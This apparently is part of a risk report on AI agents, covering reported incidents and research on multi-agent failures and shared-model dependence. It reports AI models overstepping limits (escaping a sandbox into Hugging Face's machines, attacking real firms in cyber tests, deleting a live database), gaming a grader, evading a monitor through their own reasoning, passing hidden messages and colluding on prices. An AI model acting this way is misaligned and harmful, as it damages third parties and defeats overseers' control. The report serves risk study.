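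Replit responded by separating test and live databases, improving its restore functions and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, a published application gets its own live database. With that separation, the same behaviour would have deleted only test data. Much of the detail comes from Lemkin, the affected customer, but Replit's chief executive publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

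#### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A year later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet. The sandbox could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. From 8 July 2026, the models exploited a previously unknown weakness in the service to get out. They then used login details that other people had accidentally left in public, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code on 41 of its production machines and download four private code repositories.

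The agents were trying to cheat on their test and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the results. The test added to the pressure to cheat because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package service. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for probing the systems around them.

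The package service made the intrusion possible from inside a sandbox. OpenAI had blocked the direct route to the internet but left an indirect one, which was adequate only as long as no model could find and exploit it. OpenAI also missed early signs. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After the service failed on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents began to use another weakness the next day.

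Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the paths that had let a malicious dataset run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Software that runs code from a dataset has much the same flaw as a model that obeys an instruction in a supplier's notice, because both treat outside data as commands. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands, so the company used a downloadable model on its own computers. OpenAI recognised on 20 July that its tests were connected to the intrusion, stopped the tests and later shut down the research model.

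#### Four tests that reached real systems

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it eventually found four incidents. All occurred in exercises from the same outside partner, in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

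Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents the company found. In one, a fictional company in the evaluation had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installed such packages automatically, so the harm reached a firm the model had never targeted. In the third, an internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to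 abort its task.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as intended. By September it put more weight on the models' behaviour. Anthropic had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task and were reckless about the consequences. By contrast, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clearer statement of scope might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, even if the model still had internet access.

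The harm needed both an open connection and a model that kept going after signs that its target was real, so it makes little sense to divide the blame into percentages. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. A model that reliably stopped at the first sign of a real target would also have done little damage, even with an open connection. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Changing the model can therefore greatly change the risk, even if the connection stays the same. The newer models' result is hard to interpret, though, because they acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

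Anthropic stopped its hacking tests when it discovered the problem, informed the affected companies, added live monitoring and set new requirements for partners. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and there are more safeguards. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases therefore show how a connection can fail, but they are poor evidence of how often an ordering agent would cause harm.

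### The reliability of a chain of steps

Most integration failures are likely to be far less dramatic, and many will come from small errors that add up. Suppose a hospital agent's weekly order takes twenty steps, such as reading the stock record, converting the units and choosing a delivery date. Each step is 99.5% reliable, and the order is right only if all twenty go right. The chance of that is 0.995 multiplied by itself twenty times:

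0.995^20 ≈ 0.905

So about one order in ten goes wrong, although each step fails only once in 200 attempts. Across fifty hospitals, this means nearly five wrong orders a week. The probability that all fifty orders are right in a given week is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, so this would happen roughly once every three years.

This calculation treats failures as independent, meaning that one step's failure makes no other failure more or less likely. That assumption is wrong when failures share a cause. Suppose each step is 99.9% reliable in nineteen weeks out of twenty, but in the remaining week the wholesaler changes the format of its notices and reliability drops to 91.9% for every agent. The average is still 99.5%, but about one hospital's order goes wrong in a normal week and about 41 go wrong in the bad week.

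| | Steady reliability | Occasional bad week |
|---|---|---|
| Average reliability of a step | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Wrong orders in a normal week | About 5 | About 1 |
| Wrong orders in a bad week | Not applicable | About 41 |
| Average wrong orders per week | About 5 | About 3 |

The second pattern has fewer wrong orders on average but is much more dangerous, because hospitals can usually lend one another medicine when five of them have a problem, but not when 41 do. A test that measures only average reliability can't detect this danger.

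Checks between steps can greatly reduce failures. If a check after each step catches 90% of errors and the agent then corrects them, the failure rate per step falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and 99% of orders come out right. A single check at the end would have to catch 90% of wrong orders to do as well, and an error may be harder to spot by then, since an order for "20" looks normal whether it means vials or boxes. The agent may also have already made a payment that nobody can reverse.

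Checks can also raise false alarms. If each check wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps, about 18% of orders will trigger at least one false alarm, affecting nine hospitals a week. Staff would see about twice as many false alarms as real errors and might start to approve everything.

The benefit also depends on the check failing for different reasons from the step it examines. If half of all errors are misreadings that the checker shares, perhaps because it uses the same model, only about 95% of orders are correct, instead of 99%. Anthropic found a real example when it ran one of its AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

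## What can go wrong when many AI agents interact

Checks between steps can catch an agent's mistakes, but a group of agents can fail even when none of them makes a mistake. Each may read its data correctly, follow its instructions and stay within its permissions, yet the way the agents react to one another can still cause harm. Developers usually test an agent alone, in a setting where nothing adapts to what it does. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a system can work as intended in such a test and still contribute to serious harm across a network. Darius and colleagues cite an experiment with groups of language models in which researchers could not predict a group's behaviour by adding up its members' results.

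### An ordering spiral without a faulty agent

Suppose a false report of a coming shortage reaches all fifty hospitals. Each agent has instructions to build a small reserve when supplies look uncertain, so it aims to receive 25 units a week instead of 20. It also has instructions to allow for short deliveries by dividing this target by last week's fill rate, the share of its order that arrived.

Last week's orders arrived in full, so each agent starts by ordering 25 units. The orders total 1,250 units, but the wholesaler has only 1,000, so it fills 80% of each order. The next week each agent orders 25 ÷ 0.8 = 31.25 units.

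| Week | Order per hospital | Total orders | Fill rate | Each hospital receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1,250 | 80% | 20 |
| 2 | 31.25 | About 1,563 | 64% | 20 |
| 3 | 39.06 | About 1,953 | 51.2% | 20 |

Orders grow by a quarter each week, while deliveries stay the same. By week ten the total would exceed 9,300 units. No agent has broken its instructions, and every hospital still receives what it needs. But the wholesaler can no longer tell how much medicine patients use, and a manufacturer that trusted the orders might double production unnecessarily. A hospital that orders less than the others also receives less. If one ordered only 20 units in week four while the others repeated their week-three orders, it would receive about 10.

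Withdrawing the false report would stop the growth but not reverse it. If every agent returned to a target of 20 in week four, each would divide 20 by 0.512 and order 39 units again.

A test of one agent would reveal almost none of this. The fill rate is 1,000 divided by total orders, so each agent's next order is:

25 ÷ (1,000 ÷ total orders) = total orders ÷ 40

If fewer than 40 hospitals use this rule and the rest always order 20 units, orders eventually settle. If 40 or more use it, orders grow without limit.

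| Hospitals using the rule | Their weekly order settles at | Each other hospital receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 25 | 19.9 |
| 30 | 40 | 12.5 |
| 39 | 220 | 2.3 |
| 50 | Never settles | No other hospitals |

Even a test with ten such agents would show orders settling below 27 units. To find the spiral, the developer would have to run a test with a limited supply and close to the real number of agents.

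In the bullwhip effect, which predates AI, small changes in customer demand cause growing swings in orders further up a supply chain. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) lists its four classic causes as demand forecasting, ordering in batches, rationing and price fluctuations. Human purchasing clerks could therefore cause the same swings, so the marginal risk from AI agents depends on whether they cause these swings more often, faster or in larger numbers.

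### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. In a driving simulation, the researchers trained one GPT-3.5 model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Either rule works well when all drivers follow it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

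In a conflict, agents have different but overlapping goals and reach an outcome that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. The ordering spiral fits this because if every hospital ordered 20 units, all would receive the same amount of medicine and the wholesaler would know the real demand. Hammond and colleagues give a more everyday example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose later.

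Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, usually at someone else's expense. It can be tacit, meaning that the parties keep prices high without ever agreeing to. The best real-world evidence that Hammond and colleagues cite comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Where two stations competed, adoption raised profit margins by 28%. Agents that communicate might hide it. In a laboratory test, GPT-4 passed secret messages inside ordinary text undetected 26% of the time.

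More capable models may reduce miscoordination, since they communicate and reason about other agents more effectively. The same improvements could make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' goals work against the outcome people want.

Seven factors make these failures likelier. The hospital examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Factor | How it could affect the hospitals |
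|---|---|
| Information asymmetries: agents know different things | Each agent sees its own deliveries but not the other hospitals' real needs |
| Network effects: connections turn small changes into large ones | All fifty agents react to the same wholesaler's fill rate |
| Selection pressures: training or customers favour certain behaviour | Hospitals keep the agents that got the most medicine in the last shortage |
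| Destabilising dynamics: reactions feed on one another | Larger orders lower the fill rate, which leads to larger orders |
| Commitment and trust: agents can't make credible promises | No agent can rely on the other 49 to return to 20 units |
| Emergent agency: a group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Agents together gain the power to dictate terms to a supplier |
| Multi-agent security: interaction opens new routes for attack | A forged shortage notice passes from agent to agent |

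The evidence for these factors varies in strength. For network effects, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions the model could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to below 60% by the eighth rewrite. The test was controlled, but the model is now very old. For destabilising dynamics, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash but didn't cause it.

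In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare. By July 2026, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had improvised a message board to discuss their tasks, so unplanned cooperation between agents has now happened outside the laboratory as well.

### The Fraunhofer scenarios

Darius and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems looked for group effects that could damage a large part of society. They reviewed earlier research, developed diagrams that show which agents inform, instruct or influence one another, and wrote two scenarios, one about electricity and one about social welfare. From all of this they drew a list of 17 risks. The study does not measure how often such risks occur. Darius and colleagues knew of no welfare system that used interacting agents, and they did not claim that such systems or their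 risks will inevitably appear.

They use a classification of emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a whole system that arises from interaction and that nobody could deduce from the parts alone. It comes from the computer scientist Jochen Fromm and has four types:

- **Type I:** the parts produce an effect, but the whole does not feed back on them. A mechanical watch is an example.
- **Type II:** the whole also influences the parts. The feedback can keep the system stable (IIa) or drive it out of control (IIb).
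- **Type III:** many feedback loops operate at once, some reinforcing a change and others restraining it.
- **Type IV:** entirely new kinds of system appear, such as life or culture. Darius and colleagues leave this type out.

The ordering spiral is type IIb, since large orders lower the fill rate and a low fill rate leads to larger orders.

#### The smart grid

In the electricity scenario, agents manage homes with solar panels and batteries, bundle many homes into "virtual power plants" that trade on the market, and help run national and cross-border grids. Herding starts with something small, such as a favourable forecast. Several trading agents buy, the price rises, and other agents buy because it is rising. News services report the trend, which attracts more buyers, until the price has little to do with the cost of electricity and can suddenly collapse.

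Tacit collusion develops less visibly. One company's agent raises its price slightly, a competitor's agent detects the increase and matches it because it can earn more without losing customers, and the first agent keeps the higher price. Both patterns are type IIb. If some agents follow trends, others bet against those trends, and a third group sends false signals to exploit the trend followers, the market can move through irregular bubbles and crashes, which is type III.

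In the most severe part of the scenario, agents develop efficient signals of their own to balance the grid, and human operators can't interpret them. A fault or an attacker's false signal then disrupts the agents' coordination, and failures spread through the grid until it blacks out. Darius and colleagues support the last step with real cases, such as the 2003 blackout in Italy, where failures passed between the power and communication networks. That blackout shows that connected infrastructure can fail in a cascade, but not that AI agents would start one. The study gives no probability for the earlier steps, all of which would have to occur.

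#### Social welfare

In the welfare scenario, citizens' agents apply for benefits and government agents assess the applications. One government agent labels an applicant "high risk", partly because of a postcode that correlates with ethnicity. Other agencies receive the label without the reasoning behind it and treat it as fact. Their agents use similar data and reach similar conclusions, which looks like independent confirmation. Inspectors then check people with this label more often and find more irregularities, which appears to justify the label.

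Some people stop applying for help, and the agencies interpret the fall in applications as a fall in need. The agencies now operate a system that ranks citizens, although nobody set out to build one. The scenario draws on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods. SyRI is good evidence that risk scores can harm particular groups, but it was not a network of AI agents, so the later stages of the scenario remain a projection.

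#### The taxonomy

Darius and colleagues sort the 17 risks into seven categories.

| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Communication | Too little interaction; oversensitivity to changes in others' behaviour; communication that people can't control |
| Start-up | Early decisions, including wrong ones, that spread and persist |
| Limit (harmful long-run patterns) | Declining quality when agents train on one another's output; overly close coupling; herding; sensible individual choices that reinforce a harmful pattern |
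| Exit | Distrust that leads agents to leave the system |
| Coalition-building | Echo chambers; control by a small group; tacit collusion |
| Resource management | Misuse of a shared resource; discriminatory allocation |
| Complexification | Unpredictable evolution; unsafe groups of individually safe agents; chaotic switching between harmful patterns |

The categories overlap, and Darius and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not comprehensive. Its main advantage over the framework of Hammond and colleagues is that it traces how a local decision could affect society, as an assessment of systemic risk must. An assessor could use the table as a list of questions, but not to decide which risk deserves the most attention.

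### Experiments on pricing

According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), earlier pricing algorithms had a limited practical ability to collude because they often needed long training and competitors could exploit them. Language models don't need that training, so researchers have tested whether they also keep prices high.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1 sell competing products over many rounds. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits, but not the formula that determined demand. The researchers compared the resulting prices with the competitive level, at which no seller can gain by changing only its own price.

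Their theory predicts that patience matters. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per round at a high price. One could undercut the other and earn 15 once, but both would then earn 6 in every later round. If a seller values each round at δ times the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1, it does better to keep the high price when:

10 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ ÷ (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least 5/9 (about 0.56), so only a patient seller has a reason to keep prices high without any agreement. Keppo and colleagues set the agents' patience by telling them how far ahead to maximise profit.

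| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents (control) | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Patient agents with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

In the control, the same model priced competitively when its instructions made it short-sighted, so it is unlikely to be a model that overprices everything. Most differences between sellers weakened collusion. Pairing a language model with an older type of learning algorithm left prices only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. But a difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. A regulator therefore can't assume that every kind of variety among agents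 will protect customers.

Keppo and colleagues found the same main patterns with GPT-5-mini, and explicit instructions to avoid collusion affected its behaviour. They measured prices, not motives, and make no claim about how the models arrive at those prices, though the reason makes little difference to customers who pay 22% more.

### Experiments on supply chains and shared resources

The experiments closest to the hospital example use the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order, but only the retailer sees customer demand, and deliveries arrive after a delay. Players tend to forget about goods already on the way and order too much.

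Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the players with language models in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*. The agents' orders varied from run to run even when customer demand was identical, and the variation grew from the retailer to the factory. With many older models, costs were around ten times those of human teams, and total costs varied by 13% to 46% of their average between identical runs. Newer models did better, and replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. Because all four players in the game share the goal of a low total cost, this supports the expectation that progress reduces miscoordination.

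*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested newer small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, in a similar chain of four companies. Each model played six games of 12 rounds, half of them with a fire at the supplier's plant. The variance of retailers' orders was 7 to 25 times the variance of customer demand, and the variance of suppliers' orders was 13 to 179 times the variance of customer demand.

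In a scripted control without the fire, companies that simply passed on the orders they received had ratios of about 1 or less. In a second control, also without the fire, companies followed a textbook ordering rule and had ratios of about 6 at the retailer and 41 at the supplier, so some amplification comes from ordinary stock management. DeepSeek's model amplified orders more than the textbook rule at every level, while GLM's often amplified them about as much or less. The agents caused the swings mostly by ordering nothing for several rounds and then placing a large order, although large orders brought no saving.

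Amar's most useful finding is that the results were unreliable. When she repeated games with the same model and customer demand, one supplier's ratio changed from 8 to 134. The fire seemed to make the swings in GPT-6 Luna's factory orders about six times as large in one set of runs, but it made hardly any difference in another. No agent proposed a secret payment, but the game offered no way to make one, and the agents knew that the system recorded violations.

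When agents share a resource, each gains by taking more, but the group needs everyone to hold back. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of agents fished a lake, grazed animals on common land or managed pollution. Of the fifteen models tested, even the best kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Once one agent took too much, others often did the same. The best performers included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both long since replaced, so the 54% figure is weak evidence of how current models would behave.

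### Larger populations

Most of these experiments involve two to five agents, far fewer than fifty hospitals would use. Work on larger groups has concentrated on conventions, such as which name to use for an object. In one design, agents meet in pairs and try to match each other's choice, without knowing that they belong to a larger population. A shared convention eventually spreads through the whole group. Darius and colleagues report that a minority committed to another convention can convert everyone once it reaches a critical size.

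The groups can also develop a bias that their members lack. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) reports that populations came to favour certain choices even though each agent showed no preference when tested alone. Critics had suggested that the models were repeating what they had read about such games. The paper argues that an agent that knows a good strategy still can't tell from that which convention will win, so it has to adapt to the others it meets. The strength and direction of the bias differ between models.

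*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) finds that coordination can strengthen, create or overturn individual biases, and that the effect doesn't change in proportion to the number of agents. A test with five agents may therefore be a poor guide to how fifty would behave.

Testing large groups takes a lot of compute because each agent has to consult a model in every round. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reduces this by having each model write its strategy once, as a program. Developers can then read the programs and reject dangerous ones before anyone uses them. But an agent running a fixed program can't invent a new approach halfway through, so this method could miss behaviour like the improvised message board.

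### From the laboratory to deployed agents

There is good evidence that these effects exist. The bullwhip effect appeared in separate experiments with different language models, and researchers have found it in human players for decades. There is both field and laboratory evidence of collusion. According to Keppo and colleagues, the study of German petrol stations found higher margins only where every local competitor had adopted an algorithm, as one would expect if the algorithms were responding to one another. But those algorithms were not language models, and Keppo and colleagues note that language-model pricing is too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

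The size of the effects is much less certain. Real sellers use different models, instructions and data, and most such differences lowered prices in the pricing experiment. The 22% price increase between two identical agents therefore probably overestimates the effect in a varied market with many sellers. It may be realistic for a small market where two firms buy the same pricing service.

Real supply chains also involve people and contracts. A wholesaler that received orders for 1,953 units from hospitals that had always ordered 1,000 would probably call someone to check. Agents that place orders every few minutes, instead of every week, would leave less time for such checks. More realistic test environments are becoming available, such as *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which consumers' agents deal with restaurants' agents. Researchers can introduce fake credentials or prompt injection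 into it.

These experiments can help an assessor choose what to test, for instance whether orders grow when supply is fixed, or whether prices stay high when a competitor could undercut them. An assessor cannot use them to estimate how many deployed groups of agents will fail in a year. Amar's repeated games suggest that even a comparison between two models may need far more than three runs.

### When interaction corrects errors

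Interaction can also make a group more reliable than its members. In the best set-up that Long and colleagues tested, agents cut costs in the Beer Game by up to 80% compared with teams from 12 student groups. The agents ran on Qwen-3 4B, a small model, with carefully written instructions, shared data and limits on orders. Because these agents were well managed, the result doesn't show what happens when fifty organisations each set up an agent without consulting the others.

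*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also finds that language models reproduce the bullwhip effect, though their orders vary much less than people's, and that sharing information reduces the effect for most groups. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* reviews research finding that negotiation between agents can reduce it too. Too little interaction can also be harmful. Darius and colleagues describe a simulation in which two agents that had to collect items but couldn't communicate chased each other instead of splitting up to cover a large area.

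Communication is only a partial remedy. Amar's agents used their message board mainly to share orders, stock levels and forecasts, and still amplified demand. Information that helps buyers avoid a spiral can also help sellers keep prices high. In the pricing experiment, collusion weakened when one agent saw less of its competitor's past prices. Whether agents should share more depends on whether the public benefits from their cooperation.

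An agent that returned to ordering 20 units alone would lose half its hospital's supply, so none has a reason to go first. If the agents could tell one another what their hospitals really needed, and trust the answers, all fifty could return to 20 in the same week without any hospital receiving less.

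## When many organisations depend on the same model

Fifty hospitals can run short of supplies at the same time even if their agents never react to one another, because the agents may all depend on the same model or on similar ones. The model's provider can have an outage, so that no agent can place an order. The model can keep running but make the same mistake everywhere, for example by reading "temporarily limited" as "discontinued". Models from different developers can also make the same mistake, because the developers trained them on similar data with similar methods. A backup model provider helps with an outage but does little about a mistake that most models make.

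Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop.

### How correlation changes the risk

Suppose each hospital has a 1% chance of failing to get its order through in any week. Let n be the number of hospitals, p the chance that any one of them fails, and r the correlation between the failures of any two. If r is 0, one hospital's failure makes another's no more likely. If r is 1, all the hospitals fail together or not at all. The average number of failures is np, and the variance, which measures how far the number tends to stray from that average, is:

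np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The part before the square brackets is the variance if the hospitals fail independently. The brackets account for each hospital's correlation with the other n − 1. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives the typical spread as a number of hospitals.

| Correlation r | Average failures per week | Value of the brackets | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
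| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 5.0 |

If failures are independent, the chance that ten or more of the fifty hospitals fail in the same week is about 7 in 100 billion. If the failures all share one cause, all fifty hospitals fail together in 1% of weeks, or about once every two years.

The correlation r doesn't fully describe the risk, because very different patterns of failure can produce the same r. Suppose the hospitals order through separate services in most weeks, but all use one shared service in a random one week out of five. If every service has a 1% chance of failing each week, r is 0.2, and all fifty hospitals fail together about once a decade. Suppose instead that nothing goes wrong in most weeks, but about once every 21 weeks a confusing stock notice gives each hospital a 21% chance of failing. Again r is about 0.2, but roughly ten hospitals fail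 together two or three times a year, and a failure of all fifty is practically impossible. Hospitals that can lend one another medicine might cope when ten fail, but not when all fifty do.

### Outages at AI providers

OpenAI publishes detailed accounts of its outages, which makes them easy to study but isn't evidence that its service is less reliable than its rivals'. On 9 June 2025, a routine system update began disconnecting the GPU servers that run its models from the network. According to OpenAI, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and about 25% of requests from other companies' software failed at the peak. Three more outages followed within twelve days in July 2026.

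| Start | What failed | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | ChatGPT and the programming interface | About 15 hours | A routine update disconnected servers |
| 14 July 2026 | ChatGPT on the web | 40 minutes | A routing change sent traffic to too few machines |
| 23 July 2026 | ChatGPT, the programming interface and the coding tool Codex | Nearly 7 hours | Maintenance at an infrastructure provider went wrong |
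| 25 July 2026 | The same three services | About 85 minutes, in two periods | An incompatible update disrupted an internal service |

All four outages began with a change meant to be harmless. OpenAI ended the 14 July outage by reversing the routing change (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI (2026), the 25 July outage reached several products because the update disrupted a service that handled logins and other critical functions.

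The longest of the July outages started at OpenAI's infrastructure provider. OpenAI (2026) reports that the provider's maintenance system extended routine work to more network devices than intended and removed some of the routes that carried traffic. After the first recovery, the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic caused a second wave of disruption, so the outage was also a small cascade. A hospital using OpenAI's models that day depended on the infrastructure provider too, although it probably had no contract with it.

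On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "compute partners".

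Three months earlier, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was renting a SpaceX data centre for $1.25 billion a month. The Memphis failure may therefore have affected Claude as well as Grok, but no public information confirmed a common cause when Xinhua published its report. In any case, a hospital group that splits its orders between two rival developers could be relying on the same data centre for both.

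The companies report failed requests but not what their customers lost, so we can't tell from their reports how much harm the outages did. A hospital that uses the model to place a weekly order can usually wait 15 hours for it to come back, but a hospital that uses it to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first can't. Partial outages produce a correlation below 1, because some requests still get through.

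### What financial authorities are watching

Financial regulators have long worried about banks all relying on the same outside firm, and they now apply the same concern to AI. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the global financial system, identified dependence on outside providers and the concentration of those providers as key vulnerabilities, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). The FSB's later report, *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025), includes a case study of the AI supply chain.

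In its announcement of that study, the Financial Stability Board (2025) named criticality, concentration and substitutability as sources of vulnerability. For the hospitals, criticality is how much patient care would stop if ordering stopped. Concentration is high because all fifty use one model. Substitutability depends on whether staff still know how to order by telephone. A hospital can judge criticality and substitutability for itself, but it needs information about the other 49 to judge concentration.

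Regulators lack much of that information too. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the FSB's view that outside dependencies and market correlations are "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because data are limited. The FSB's warnings are therefore better evidence of where a failure could spread than of how likely a failure is.

In 2026 the FSB's attention moved towards frontier models and cyberattacks. MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in June the FSB warned that fixing software weaknesses was important but could add to the problems if firms rushed it. The FSB then consulted on sound practices for using AI. According to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, these include managing supply chain concentration and planning for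 business continuity. In an August letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, asked financial institutions to ensure that they could recover from incidents and that their critical providers were resilient (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

### A more accurate algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

A shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when it does not malfunction. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The recruiters are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms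 the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should use whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better in total if both firms kept their recruiters. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The second is that the firm that hires second does better when its rival ranks less accurately.

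A small example follows one of the ranking models they use. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely for a recruiter, and 0.46 times as likely for the algorithm. The recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm 59.8%. The average value of each firm's hire is:

| Choice | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
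| Both use recruiters | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| A uses the algorithm, B a recruiter | 6.38 | 6.14 |
| Both use the algorithm | 6.18 | 6.18 |

Firm A does better with the algorithm than with a recruiter, whether firm B uses a recruiter (6.38 against 6.21) or the algorithm (6.18 against 6.14). The same is true for B, so both adopt the algorithm, and each ends up slightly worse off than when both used recruiters (6.18 against 6.21). When both firms use the same ranking, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own recruiter, it could have hired that recruiter's first choice whenever it differed from the algorithm's.

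The loss here is only about 0.5%, and it disappears if the algorithm improves a little. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 61% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. One example with two firms has a loss of about 4%, and in another with three firms the average value falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. Larger losses are possible in theory, but under another standard model of ranking, sharing has no effect.

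Later work has found limits to how bad the outcome can be. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, report that in a related model, firms free to choose their own ranking method end up with at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, and usually much more. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studies, though it does not settle the question for other models.

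This theory doesn't fit ordering a standard medicine, because one box is as good as another, but it might fit choosing a substitute during a shortage. If all fifty agents rank the substitutes identically, they share any errors in the ranking, and once the early buyers have taken the first choice, the rest move down the same list.

### Similar mistakes in different models

Buying from several developers would solve much of this problem if their models made independent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on more than 350 models. They used two public collections of multiple-choice answers and looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

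| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

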